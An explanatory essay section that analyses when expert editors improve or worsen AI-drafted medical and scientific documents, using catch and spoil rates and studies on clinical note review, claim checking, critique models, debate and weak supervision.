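Here the catch rate, *r*, is the share of wrong drafts that the editor fixes, and the spoil rate, *s*, is the share of right drafts that the editor spoils. The table shows the results for 1,000 drafts if *r* is 40% and *s* is 3%.

| Accuracy of the drafts | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts spoiled | Accuracy after editing | Harmful share of the edits that changed correctness |
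|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% | 23% |
| 90% | 40 | 27 | 91.3% | 40% |
| 95% | 20 | 28.5 | 94.2% | 59% |
| 99% | 4 | 29.7 | 96.4% | 88% |

The editor is equally skilled in every row, and is 13 times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to spoil a right one. But a 95% accurate model produces 19 right drafts for every wrong one, so the editor spoils more drafts than they fix.

Gains and losses are equal when:

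*a = r ÷ (r + s)*

This editor breaks even when the model is about 93% accurate (0.40 ÷ 0.43). To improve the drafts of a model that is 95% accurate, the editor would have to spoil fewer than 2.1% of the correct ones. For a model that is 99% accurate, the limit is about 0.4%.

At 95% accuracy, about 59% of the edits that change whether a draft is right make it wrong. If a developer turned those edits into preference pairs for training, most of the pairs would mark the wrong answer as better. Removing ungrounded edits would not fully solve this, because a physician can replace the right diagnosis with a wrong one that the transcript also seems to support.

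Adding more editors of the same kind doesn't help either. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models how accuracy changes when a language model repeatedly revises its own answers. It uses two rates defined in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), the chance of keeping a right answer (1 − *s*) and the chance of correcting a wrong one (*r*). If those rates stay constant, accuracy moves toward *r* ÷ (*r* + *s*) from any starting point. With the editor in the table, each round closes 43% of the remaining gap to that limit. Drafts that start at 80% accuracy rise to 85.6% after one round and 88.8% after two, while those that start at 95% fall to 94.2% and then 93.7%.

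Yang and colleagues measured accuracy over five rounds with a range of models and tasks, and the predictions closely matched their results. They did not test people, whose rates are unlikely to stay the same. As models improve, *r* may fall because errors become rare, and *s* may fall because editors trust the drafts more and change less.

The formula also counts all errors equally. If the errors an editor fixes are three times as harmful as the ones they introduce, the break-even point rises from 93% to about 98%. An editor who sometimes gets a minor detail wrong but reliably catches fatal doses is worth keeping even when the model is very accurate.

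Planted errors measure only *r*. To measure *s*, a hospital has to take drafts that an independent expert has judged to be right and check whether they were still right when signed. If the spoil rate is about 3%, estimating it to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,100 such drafts.

### How often experts fix and spoil a model's answers

The lung pathology trial described earlier gives enough detail to estimate both rates. The model's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologists got 26 of those right. They gave a wrong diagnosis in about 340 of the 5,144 readings where the model was right. That makes *r* about 22% and *s* about 7%, so the break-even point is roughly 76%. The model's accuracy was 97.7%, far above that.

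If the pathologists had accepted the model's diagnosis every time, their accuracy would have been about six percentage points higher. But they were making their own diagnoses with the model's help, so a physician who only corrects a finished draft might replace fewer correct answers with wrong ones.

Other research suggests that this result is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation when the AI was better alone, but when the person was better alone, the combination beat both by a similar amount.

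Two of the tasks they describe used the same experimental design and an AI system with the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

To reach 90% accuracy on the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI system's mistakes. On the review task, they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI system. If so, the editors who most need a model's help are also the worst at judging when to reject it.

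These results may be less discouraging for drafted documents. The losses came from tasks in which people chose between set options. When people created something, such as a text or image, they and the AI together did slightly better than either alone, though chance could explain that gain. An editor does both kinds of task, such as choosing a diagnosis and explaining it to a patient in writing. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested older kinds of AI.

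Medical studies have had similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies in which clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it, and correcting a finished draft is closer to working in sequence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI help did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the study was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction.

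### Physicians editing a better diagnostician

Google tested physicians' edits to notes drafted by an AI system that diagnosed more accurately than the clinicians it was compared with. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a chatbot that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. It then drafts a clinic note and a message to the patient. An overseeing physician edits both and decides whether to send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

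Actors played 60 invented patients. Each case went to g-AMIE, to a primary care physician early in their career, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kinds of documents. Twenty physicians with more experience then edited the documents without being told whether a person or the AI had written them, though they may have recognized g-AMIE's notes because they were much longer. Independent physicians rated the documents before and after editing, and an AI grader checked the diagnoses against the correct answers.

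| Author of the note | Correct condition listed first | Cases where edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 63.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career physician | 53.3% | 20.0% |

The edits did not improve g-AMIE's diagnoses in 56 of the 60 cases (93.3%). In 13 of those cases (21.7% of the total), they made the diagnosis worse. Edits to the clinicians' notes tended to improve the diagnoses.

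The formula would predict this, since the editors had the least to fix in the best notes. But Vedadi and colleagues point out that regression toward the mean could produce a similar pattern. A note that gets an unusually high rating will tend to get a lower one the second time, even if nobody has changed it.

The effect of editing also varied within the same note. Edits generally worsened g-AMIE's recommendations for tests, which were one of its strengths, but improved its recommendations for follow-up, where the nurse practitioners and physician assistants had done better than it had. The overseeing physicians were also consistently able to correct invented or misremembered details. In one note, g-AMIE had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A hospital that looked only at the average effect on diagnoses would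 overlook these benefits of editing.

Some of the apparent harm may come from edits for brevity. The physicians often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis. A rater looking for a complete note could mark down a shorter one that a busy colleague might prefer. In interviews, the physicians said they also edited for other clinicians and for billing, which the raters may not have considered.

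The physicians and the raters disagreed about what needed changing. Across all three groups, the physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections. The raters judged that the message to the patient had not received appropriate edits in 43.3% of cases. A physician's confidence that an edit matters is weak evidence that it helps, though neither figure proves who was right.

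Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, and the physicians interviewed found the editing mentally demanding.

The study has other important limits. Real patients don't follow a script, and the clinicians had no training in interviewing patients without giving advice, so they probably looked worse than they are in ordinary practice. The overseeing physicians had no specific training for their task either, and they could not examine the patients or question them directly. The results therefore apply more to a second expert who reviews a file than to a signer who has just seen the patient. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work.

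### Edits to writing that is already good

Editing can have a similar effect on style. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 869 editing sessions from the experiment on scientific abstracts described earlier. It scored the text on 25 computed measures of language, such as how clearly each sentence shows who did what and how well neighboring sentences connect.

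Before editing, the AI abstracts had clearer and better-structured sentences, while the human-written ones were more cohesive overall. These differences remained after participants made an average of about 300 small edits per abstract. Editing made the AI abstracts more concise but less clear about who was doing what. The other three groups of measures did not change significantly.

Edits improved the weakest passages and made the strongest ones worse, so the average shows neither effect clearly. As with the clinical notes, some of this could be regression toward the mean. When Da Silva and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to revise the abstracts, the lower-scoring half rose from about the 27th percentile to the 47th on average, but the higher-scoring half became less coherent. So replacing the human editor with a model would not remove the risk of making good text worse.

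These scores measure style and not truth, so an editor who corrected a false claim about a paper's results might get no credit, or even lose points if the correction made a sentence clumsier. Human readers also seemed to value some edits that did not raise the scores. In the original experiment, Hazra and colleagues found that careful style edits improved an abstract's chance of acceptance, especially when the editor knew that AI had written the abstract. The newer study shows that a lot of editing does not necessarily improve the measured quality of the writing, but it does not show that the edits were useless to readers.

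### Better answers do not show what editing would do

Some models now also write better answers to clinical questions than physicians do, at least on one demanding test. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) presents tasks from three areas of clinicians' work: patient care, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three worked on the scoring criteria for each. Specialists in the relevant field answered the same questions, with unlimited time and web access.

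In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, while physicians' answers scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 outside that product. Most of the lead over physicians therefore came from the clinical version, which can search medical literature. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and xAI's Grok 4.2 scored 36.1.

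OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. However, the test contains an unusually large share of tasks on which OpenAI's recent models had done poorly, and about a third of the tasks came from physicians who were trying to expose weaknesses. Both choices should make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a later comparison in which a panel of physicians rated answers by GPT-5.5 Instant above answers by other physicians, who again had unlimited time. The model was less likely to miss warning signs or fail to ask for more information. Hospitals might expect a physician to add such warnings and questions to a draft.

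These tests compare answers written by physicians with answers written by the model. No physician edited the model's answers, so we can't estimate *r* or *s* from the scores. A physician who writes a worse answer than the model might still notice a dangerous sentence in the model's answer, but might also replace a good recommendation with a worse one. The test could measure the effect of editing if physicians edited the model's answers and the same graders scored them before and after.

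The score of 59.0 can't be used as *a* in the formula because it comes from detailed scoring criteria, not from a count of right and wrong answers. The Decoder reports a figure that looks more suitable. Physicians tried the product in 6,924 conversations before its launch and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If that were the true accuracy, an editor who fixes 40% of wrong answers would do more harm than good if they spoiled more than about one right answer in 620. But the physicians may have missed errors, as physicians did with the faulty patient messages, so the true accuracy could be lower.

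### What experts can still add

An expert could accept all these results and still have good reasons to edit. They may have information the model wasn't given, or have to make a choice that depends on values. They are also responsible for the result. And a model that is better on average can still be worse than the expert on particular cases.

There is fairly good evidence that experts have useful extra information. In *Editing with AI*, the nine ophthalmologists added missing or local information 43 times and corrected wrong or ambiguous statements 27 times. One explained that patients may swim in wells in the countryside and in pools in cities, so advice about swimming after surgery depends on where the patient lives. Another corrected a draft that said no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery. A newer model might avoid the mistake about the needle, but someone would still have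 to tell it where the patient swims.

Other ophthalmologists rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and possible harm. Answers that started from a draft did better on all three than answers written from scratch. Of the 144 answers produced by each method, 14 written from scratch received a harmful rating, compared with 7 in the direct-editing group. But nobody rated the model's original drafts separately, and the doctors left 76% of the drafts in the direct-editing group unchanged. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from the model.

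Values are harder to test. The same doctors disagreed about whether advice should suit each patient or be the same for everyone. One noted that surgeons differ on when patients should return after an operation, while a hospital would want every surgeon to say "one week". An edit that replaces "one week" with "the next day" might reflect a sensible judgment about a nervous patient or only the surgeon's habit. The study did not ask patients which answer served them better, so it does not show whether they benefit from the doctors' preferences.

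An expert may also leave text unchanged despite disagreeing with it. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's "1 week" because it was "not completely wrong". A hospital that keeps an editor for their judgment loses some of the benefit if the editor changes only what they strongly disagree with.

Responsibility is a reason to have a signer, but it doesn't make the signer's edits more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test its effects. Accountability can also require signers to spend a lot of time checking drafts after the checks have become less useful. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed drafts for 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the content.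 The physicians did not report saving significant time, which the researchers attribute to the need to verify even accurate drafts in full.

Several experiments support the argument about particular cases. In the dermatology study described earlier, physicians who were right when the model was wrong kept their own answer in 31 of 48 decisions. The edits that improved g-AMIE's follow-up advice also show that an editor can improve one part of a document and harm another.

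Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases overall, but in only 60 of the 100 cases that involve a rare disease. The editor again fixes 40% of wrong drafts and spoils 3% of right ones.

| Drafts edited | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 28.5 | 94.2% |
| Only the 100 rare-disease cases | 16 | 1.8 | 96.4% |

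The same editor who lowers accuracy by editing every report raises it by editing only the cases that are hard for the model. The gain will be larger if the editor is also more accurate than the model on the rare disease.

It is hard to know which cases those are before editing. A draft may confidently name a common disease when the patient has a rare one, so nothing in the draft would show which expert should review it. Asking the model which answers it got wrong also worked poorly in some of the tests of draft selection. A hospital could instead have independent experts compare drafts with signed reports for each kind of case, and restrict editing only where it does more harm than good. The hospital should choose the kinds of case before looking at the results and confirm the findings on new cases, because if it tries enough of them, some will seem to benefit from editing by chance.

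## Helping editors who know less than the model

A physician who can't diagnose a rare disease as well as the model may still be able to check whether the patient ever took the drug mentioned in the draft. Most attempts to help such editors rely on this ability to check part of a report without being able to write a better one. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such methods in production.

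### Checking one claim at a time

VeriFact, a system developed at Stanford, compares a text about a patient with the patient's own record:

1. A language model splits the text into single claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."
2. The model splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way.
3. For each claim, a search retrieves up to 50 related facts from the record.
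4. The model labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts, and gives a reason.

In an example from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), the system found support for 27 of 30 claims in a summary of a 77-year-old man's hospital stay. It rejected the claim about intubation because, according to the notes, doctors had intubated him for procedures. It also rejected a claim about heart muscle disease and found no mention of vomiting. An editor could start with these three claims and then check the other 27 more quickly.

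HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that VeriFact agreed with clinicians' judgments 93.2% of the time in the study published in *NEJM AI*, while the highest agreement among clinicians was 88.5%. VeriFact's agreement rate was 92.7% in the earlier preprint. The published study also tested newer judging models (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, 2026), which may explain the small rise.

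The agreement figure is credible, but it does not show that VeriFact checks facts better than a clinician. Three clinicians labeled each of about 13,000 statements, and their majority view became the standard. Further clinicians settled the cases in which all three disagreed. VeriFact agreed with this consensus 93.2% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with one another 88.5% of the time. Two people who each make occasional mistakes will agree less often than either agrees with the truth. If there were only two possible labels and mistakes were independent, two clinicians who were each right 94% of the time would agree on about 89% of statements.

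The preprint's two figures also come from different units of text. VeriFact's 92.7% is for whole sentences, on which clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time. On single claims, VeriFact scored 88.8% and clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time. On the fairest reading, VeriFact performs about as well as an individual clinician on this task.

Neither figure measures the share of false claims that the checker catches. Most claims in a model's summary are true, so a checker could often agree with clinicians while missing many of the false ones. A checker that approved every claim in the 77-year-old's summary would have matched 90% of VeriFact's own labels. Clinicians also found the doubtful claims hard to judge. When at least one of the three had labeled a claim from a model's summary "not supported", agreement was only 34%, so they were rarely unanimous.

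VeriFact can go wrong at each step. It once split a sentence about several tests into separate claims, one of which was that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. The search matters even more. With the best settings for single claims, agreement fell from 88.8% to 70.9% when the search retrieved 5 facts instead of 50. The order of the facts can also change the label. One claim was that a patient was confused because of taking a sleeping pill instead of methadone. VeriFact rejected it when the most relevant facts came first but accepted it when the facts were in chronological order, although the doctors had attributed the confusion to an infection in their notes.

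VeriFact also treats the record as true, including old mistakes copied forward, and it can't find omissions because an omission leaves no claim to check. Chung and colleagues expect it to do worse on drafts that a physician has already edited, since physicians add things the record doesn't contain. A hospital should therefore run the check before the physician edits the draft.

### One sentence from a breast ultrasound

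*Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) includes a resident's description of a finding in the right breast, at nine o'clock and 6 cm from the nipple, as an "anechoic mass versus cluster of cysts with indistinct margins". An anechoic mass looks black on ultrasound, as fluid does. Suppose a model had drafted the resident's description and a radiologist had to check it with help from a system like VeriFact.

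| Claim | What the record might show | What the radiologist decides |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is in the right breast, at nine o'clock and 6 cm from the nipple | The label on the image gives the same position | Whether to trust the label |
| It is anechoic | Nothing, unless the person who did the scan noted it | Whether it looks black on the image |
| It is either a mass or a cluster of cysts | An earlier report describes cysts in the same place | Whether the new images are clear enough to rule out a mass |
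| Its margins are indistinct | Nothing | Whether the edge is really blurred, which would be more worrying in a solid mass |

The check settles the position, which takes little skill to verify, but leaves the radiologist with three questions about the image. This still helps, because each question is narrower than "Is this report right?" But a "not addressed" result doesn't show whether the edge is blurred, and a radiologist who deleted every unsupported claim would remove most of the description.

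The next step is a critique, and GPT-4o produced a real one for this sentence when it compared the resident's draft with the final report. In the final report, the attending (the senior radiologist) had called the finding a "benign cluster of cysts". GPT-4o wrote that the final report did not describe the resident's finding. The radiologist who reviewed this feedback disagreed, commenting that the findings were consistent and "only descriptors differ".

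An editor who receives such a critique has to decide whether it is true, whether it matters and what to change. Here the critique is false, because both reports describe the same spot, and an editor who accepted it might delete a real finding. It would have been more useful to ask whether the images justify dropping the possibility of a mass, but only someone who can read an ultrasound could answer that.

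### Critiques written by a second model

The largest test of critiques with experts comes from scientific peer review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR, a large AI conference, where a model commented on more than 20,000 of the researchers' reviews. Only the reviewer and the program chairs saw the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 27% of the reviewers updated their reviews. The updated reviews were 80 words longer, and judges found them more informative. These results show that experts will act on a model's comments, but they don't show that the experts made fewer errors.

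Models can find many errors in long expert texts. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several models and two commercial tools review the papers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so an editor using the best system might have had to read hundreds of comments to find the 71 that identified planted errors.

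People who know the subject may notice things that a model misses. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from the Nature journals. One rated an AI review higher than any of the human ones but said human reviews made points "that can only come from years of experience".

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the second model's work an editor should see, using online workers who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output, then looked at 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

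Showing only the search results and quotations worked best. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, workers' accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

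Accuracy was 91.3% when the model's answers were used for the sentences it was confident about and several workers judged the rest with the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. This is encouraging because the workers were less accurate overall than the model. However, showing evidence no longer helped in a later round, when the workers had become better at the task, and showing them the full output with the model's confidence made them less accurate. A hospital would need to keep testing the help it gives its editors.

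The evidence in that experiment was short quotations about a single sentence. In the dermatology study, physicians trusted wrong answers more when cited passages seemed to support them, so showing evidence without a verdict may be less safe in medicine.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a less favorable result across 3,957 questions, including some about factual claims and unsafe plans by AI agents. The study recruited 416 online raters and used the most common answer from three raters for each question. One form of help listed three possible answers with reasons. Another divided the task into parts and filled in those where the model had high confidence.

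| Type of help | Raters' accuracy overall | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | About 36% |
| Three possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Task divided into parts | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Both kinds of help made raters more accurate when the model was right, so the overall figures did not show the loss. The comparison was not randomized, so some of the difference may have other causes.

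Dividing a task into parts also left people with little to do. On one set of questions, the model had already answered 96% of the parts, and the raters mostly reviewed its answers. For a medical report, it may be better to leave a few important claims blank for the physician to fill in.

### Two models arguing before a judge

A critic may be wrong, so it may help to let the drafting model reply. In a debate, one model defends an answer, another argues against it, and a judge who knows less than either decides. This should help the judge if false claims are easier to attack than to defend. Experiments before 2025 found benefits mostly when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Those experiments may still be relevant to a physician who hasn't read the whole chart, since a debater could quote the page that matters.

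Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested the harder case in which the judge sees everything but may not understand it. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, both models could respond, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the first model's defense.

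Debate helped in three of five model pairings, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Removing the replies made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, so a hospital would have little reason to pay for a longer debate.

For debate to work, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. Neither was true in the two pairings where debate failed. The judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had given an opinion, much as a physician may stop searching after reading a draft. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis. A program is also easier to check than a diagnosis, because an example on which it fails shows that it is wrong.

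Results with human judges are weaker. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Everyone could discuss each question with GPT-4, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides did not improve accuracy overall, though it did when GPT-4 was wrong. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, arguments for both verdicts neither helped nor harmed the workers, who may have ignored them.

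Letting people investigate for themselves doesn't reliably help either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read GPT-4's long answers, researched them online, and became more confident even in the wrong ones. A physician who searches a chart for signs of the diagnosis in the draft could likewise become more confident in a wrong diagnosis, because many symptoms fit several diseases.

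None of these judges was a physician with a patient's full report. Until someone tests debate with such physicians, the best case is for a limited use of it in hospitals, in which a critic argues for the most plausible other diagnosis to a physician who has time to check the evidence.

### Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

A developer can also have a weaker supervisor label many examples and train the stronger model on those labels, in the hope that it learns the task and not the supervisor's mistakes. Someone then tests the model against answers known to be correct. If the model scores higher than its supervisor, it has done more than copy the supervisor's labels.

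Recchia and colleagues trace this method to Burns and colleagues (2024), who used a weaker model as the supervisor. Elasky and colleagues credit that study with showing that the method can work in principle. Nobody seems to have tested it since with physicians as the supervisors and full medical reports as the examples.

Whether it would work depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisors make. Suppose junior doctors label 1,000 drafts as safe or unsafe and get 100 wrong. If the errors are random, a strong model will find little pattern in them and may learn mostly from the other 900 labels. If all 100 are drafts that left out an important symptom, the model will learn that such omissions are safe. Editors' mistakes are probably more like the second case, since physicians given the same faulty patient messages tended to miss the same errors.

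The final test is also a problem because it requires reliable answers, and a hospital that had them for its hardest cases would not need a weaker supervisor for those cases. A hospital without them could test the trained model on older cases whose outcomes are now clear, but these may be easier than the cases it worries about.

### How the help can go wrong

A critic, like any second model, can share the drafting model's blind spots. In the study by Shi and colleagues, errors correlated at 0.60 between two models from different companies and at 0.41 between people and a model, even though the people were online raters with no special expertise.

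False alarms cause a different kind of harm. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) describes an AI check of 638 radiology reports that flagged 90 of them, or 14.1%. Only six had a problem the system considered critical. The other 84 flags could be correct, but each one may prompt a tired radiologist to change something, which could raise the spoil rate. A hospital could show radiologists the critical flags before they sign a report and save the others for later review.

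Editors can also follow a critique too closely. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper with the help of the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish that the critique anchored people's judgments, but anchoring would produce this pattern. If anchoring did occur, a hospital that showed several editors the same critique would get less independent evidence from their opinions than it seems.

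A clinician's reasoning can also influence a model's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 difficult published cases. Each model first worked alone, then saw the same case with a simulated clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. After seeing an expert's reasoning, models listed at least three of the expert's possible diagnoses in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%.

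Models given good expert reasoning listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, but some of that gain was copying, because the expert's list included the diagnosis. Reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis lowered the figure by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. Doctors had rated the misleading clinician's recommended next steps by how much harm they could do. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs. Keeping only the advice that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5.3%, but also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps. The published percentages imply there were only 27 potentially fatal steps, so these figures are rough.

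An easier remedy was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure. For GPT-5 without extended reasoning, misleading input reduced the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Stating the clinician's uncertainty closed this gap, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

A model that never revised its diagnoses would not be safer, because it would also keep the wrong ones. When a simulated clinician argued for a wrong diagnosis, the versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning abandoned a correct one only 5.6% to 7.3% of the time. But when their own diagnosis was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct one, they switched only about 27% of the time. GPT-4o accepted nearly every diagnosis the clinician argued for, right or wrong. Newer models may behave differently. The chats were also simulated, although Lopez and colleagues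 found similar copying when they used real physicians' answers from the trial by Everett and colleagues.

Because of this copying, software should generate both drafts and critiques before the physician enters an opinion. If a physician later changes "mild" to "moderate" and wants a model to check the change, the software could show the model both versions in random order without indicating who wrote each one.

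### Asking for something easier than a rewrite

Editors who can't write a better version may still be able to give a hospital useful information in another form.

| What the expert provides | Skill needed compared with writing the correction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A flag on a doubtful passage | Less, since the expert only has to notice a problem | Does not say what would be right |
| A ranking of two drafts | Usually less, if the important differences are visible | Both drafts may contain the same error |
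| A written critique | Nearly as much medical knowledge, but less writing | An incomplete critique leaves errors in place |
| A scoring guide | More to write the guide, less to apply it | Ignores errors that nobody anticipated |
| A later outcome, such as a biopsy result | No judgment of the text, but someone has to trace the case | Arrives late and covers only some claims |

Flagging a possible error takes the least skill. A nurse may know that a dose looks too high without knowing the right one, and can ask a pharmacist. Flags may also record doubts that don't lead to edits. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). Someone who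 looked only at the revisions would have missed most of what the experts had noticed.

Even so, the experts flagged fewer than half of the planted errors. They flagged 51% of the problems that the AI had wrongly reported and 40% of those it had failed to report, so flags probably won't solve the problem of omissions.

Ranking answers requires no writing, but recognizing the better one can be hard. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the model's preferred answer was sometimes wrong when another on its list was right. In those cases, when raters picked an answer from the list, they chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. A physician comparing two drafts could likewise prefer the one with the more familiar diagnosis. Rankings are safer for matters the physician can judge directly, such as which letter a patient would understand.

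An expert can explain the problem in a critique and leave the rewriting to a model. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) compared critiques with simple votes as guidance for a model's revisions. Critiques led to more polished text that was better organized for the field, while votes were better at removing irrelevant or excessive content. A vote may therefore be enough for a draft that is accurate but too long.

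Correcting a medical error this way takes more knowledge. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) used critiques to improve video descriptions, and required each critique to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. A physician who could write such a critique of a report could probably correct the report too. The method saves typing but doesn't help much when the physician lacks the knowledge, and someone still has to check the model's revision.

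A scoring guide lets specialists do the difficult work in advance. They could decide once that every reply about a swollen leg must ask about breathlessness and recent surgery, which can point to a blood clot. A less experienced editor could then check each reply for both questions. This is one of the few ways to help an editor notice an omission, because the guide lists what the reply should include. It works best for common problems, and an editor who follows it too closely may overlook a danger that the specialists never considered.

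Of the options in the table, only outcomes can show that the model and the expert were both wrong. For the finding in the breast, a biopsy could show whether it was a cyst or a tumor, though not whether "indistinct margins" was a fair description of the image. But radiologists mainly biopsy what looks suspicious, so a hospital that learned only from biopsies would rarely discover a cancer that the model and the editor had both classified as benign. It would also have to follow a sample of patients with benign reports and check, a year or two later, whether any had developed cancer in the same place.
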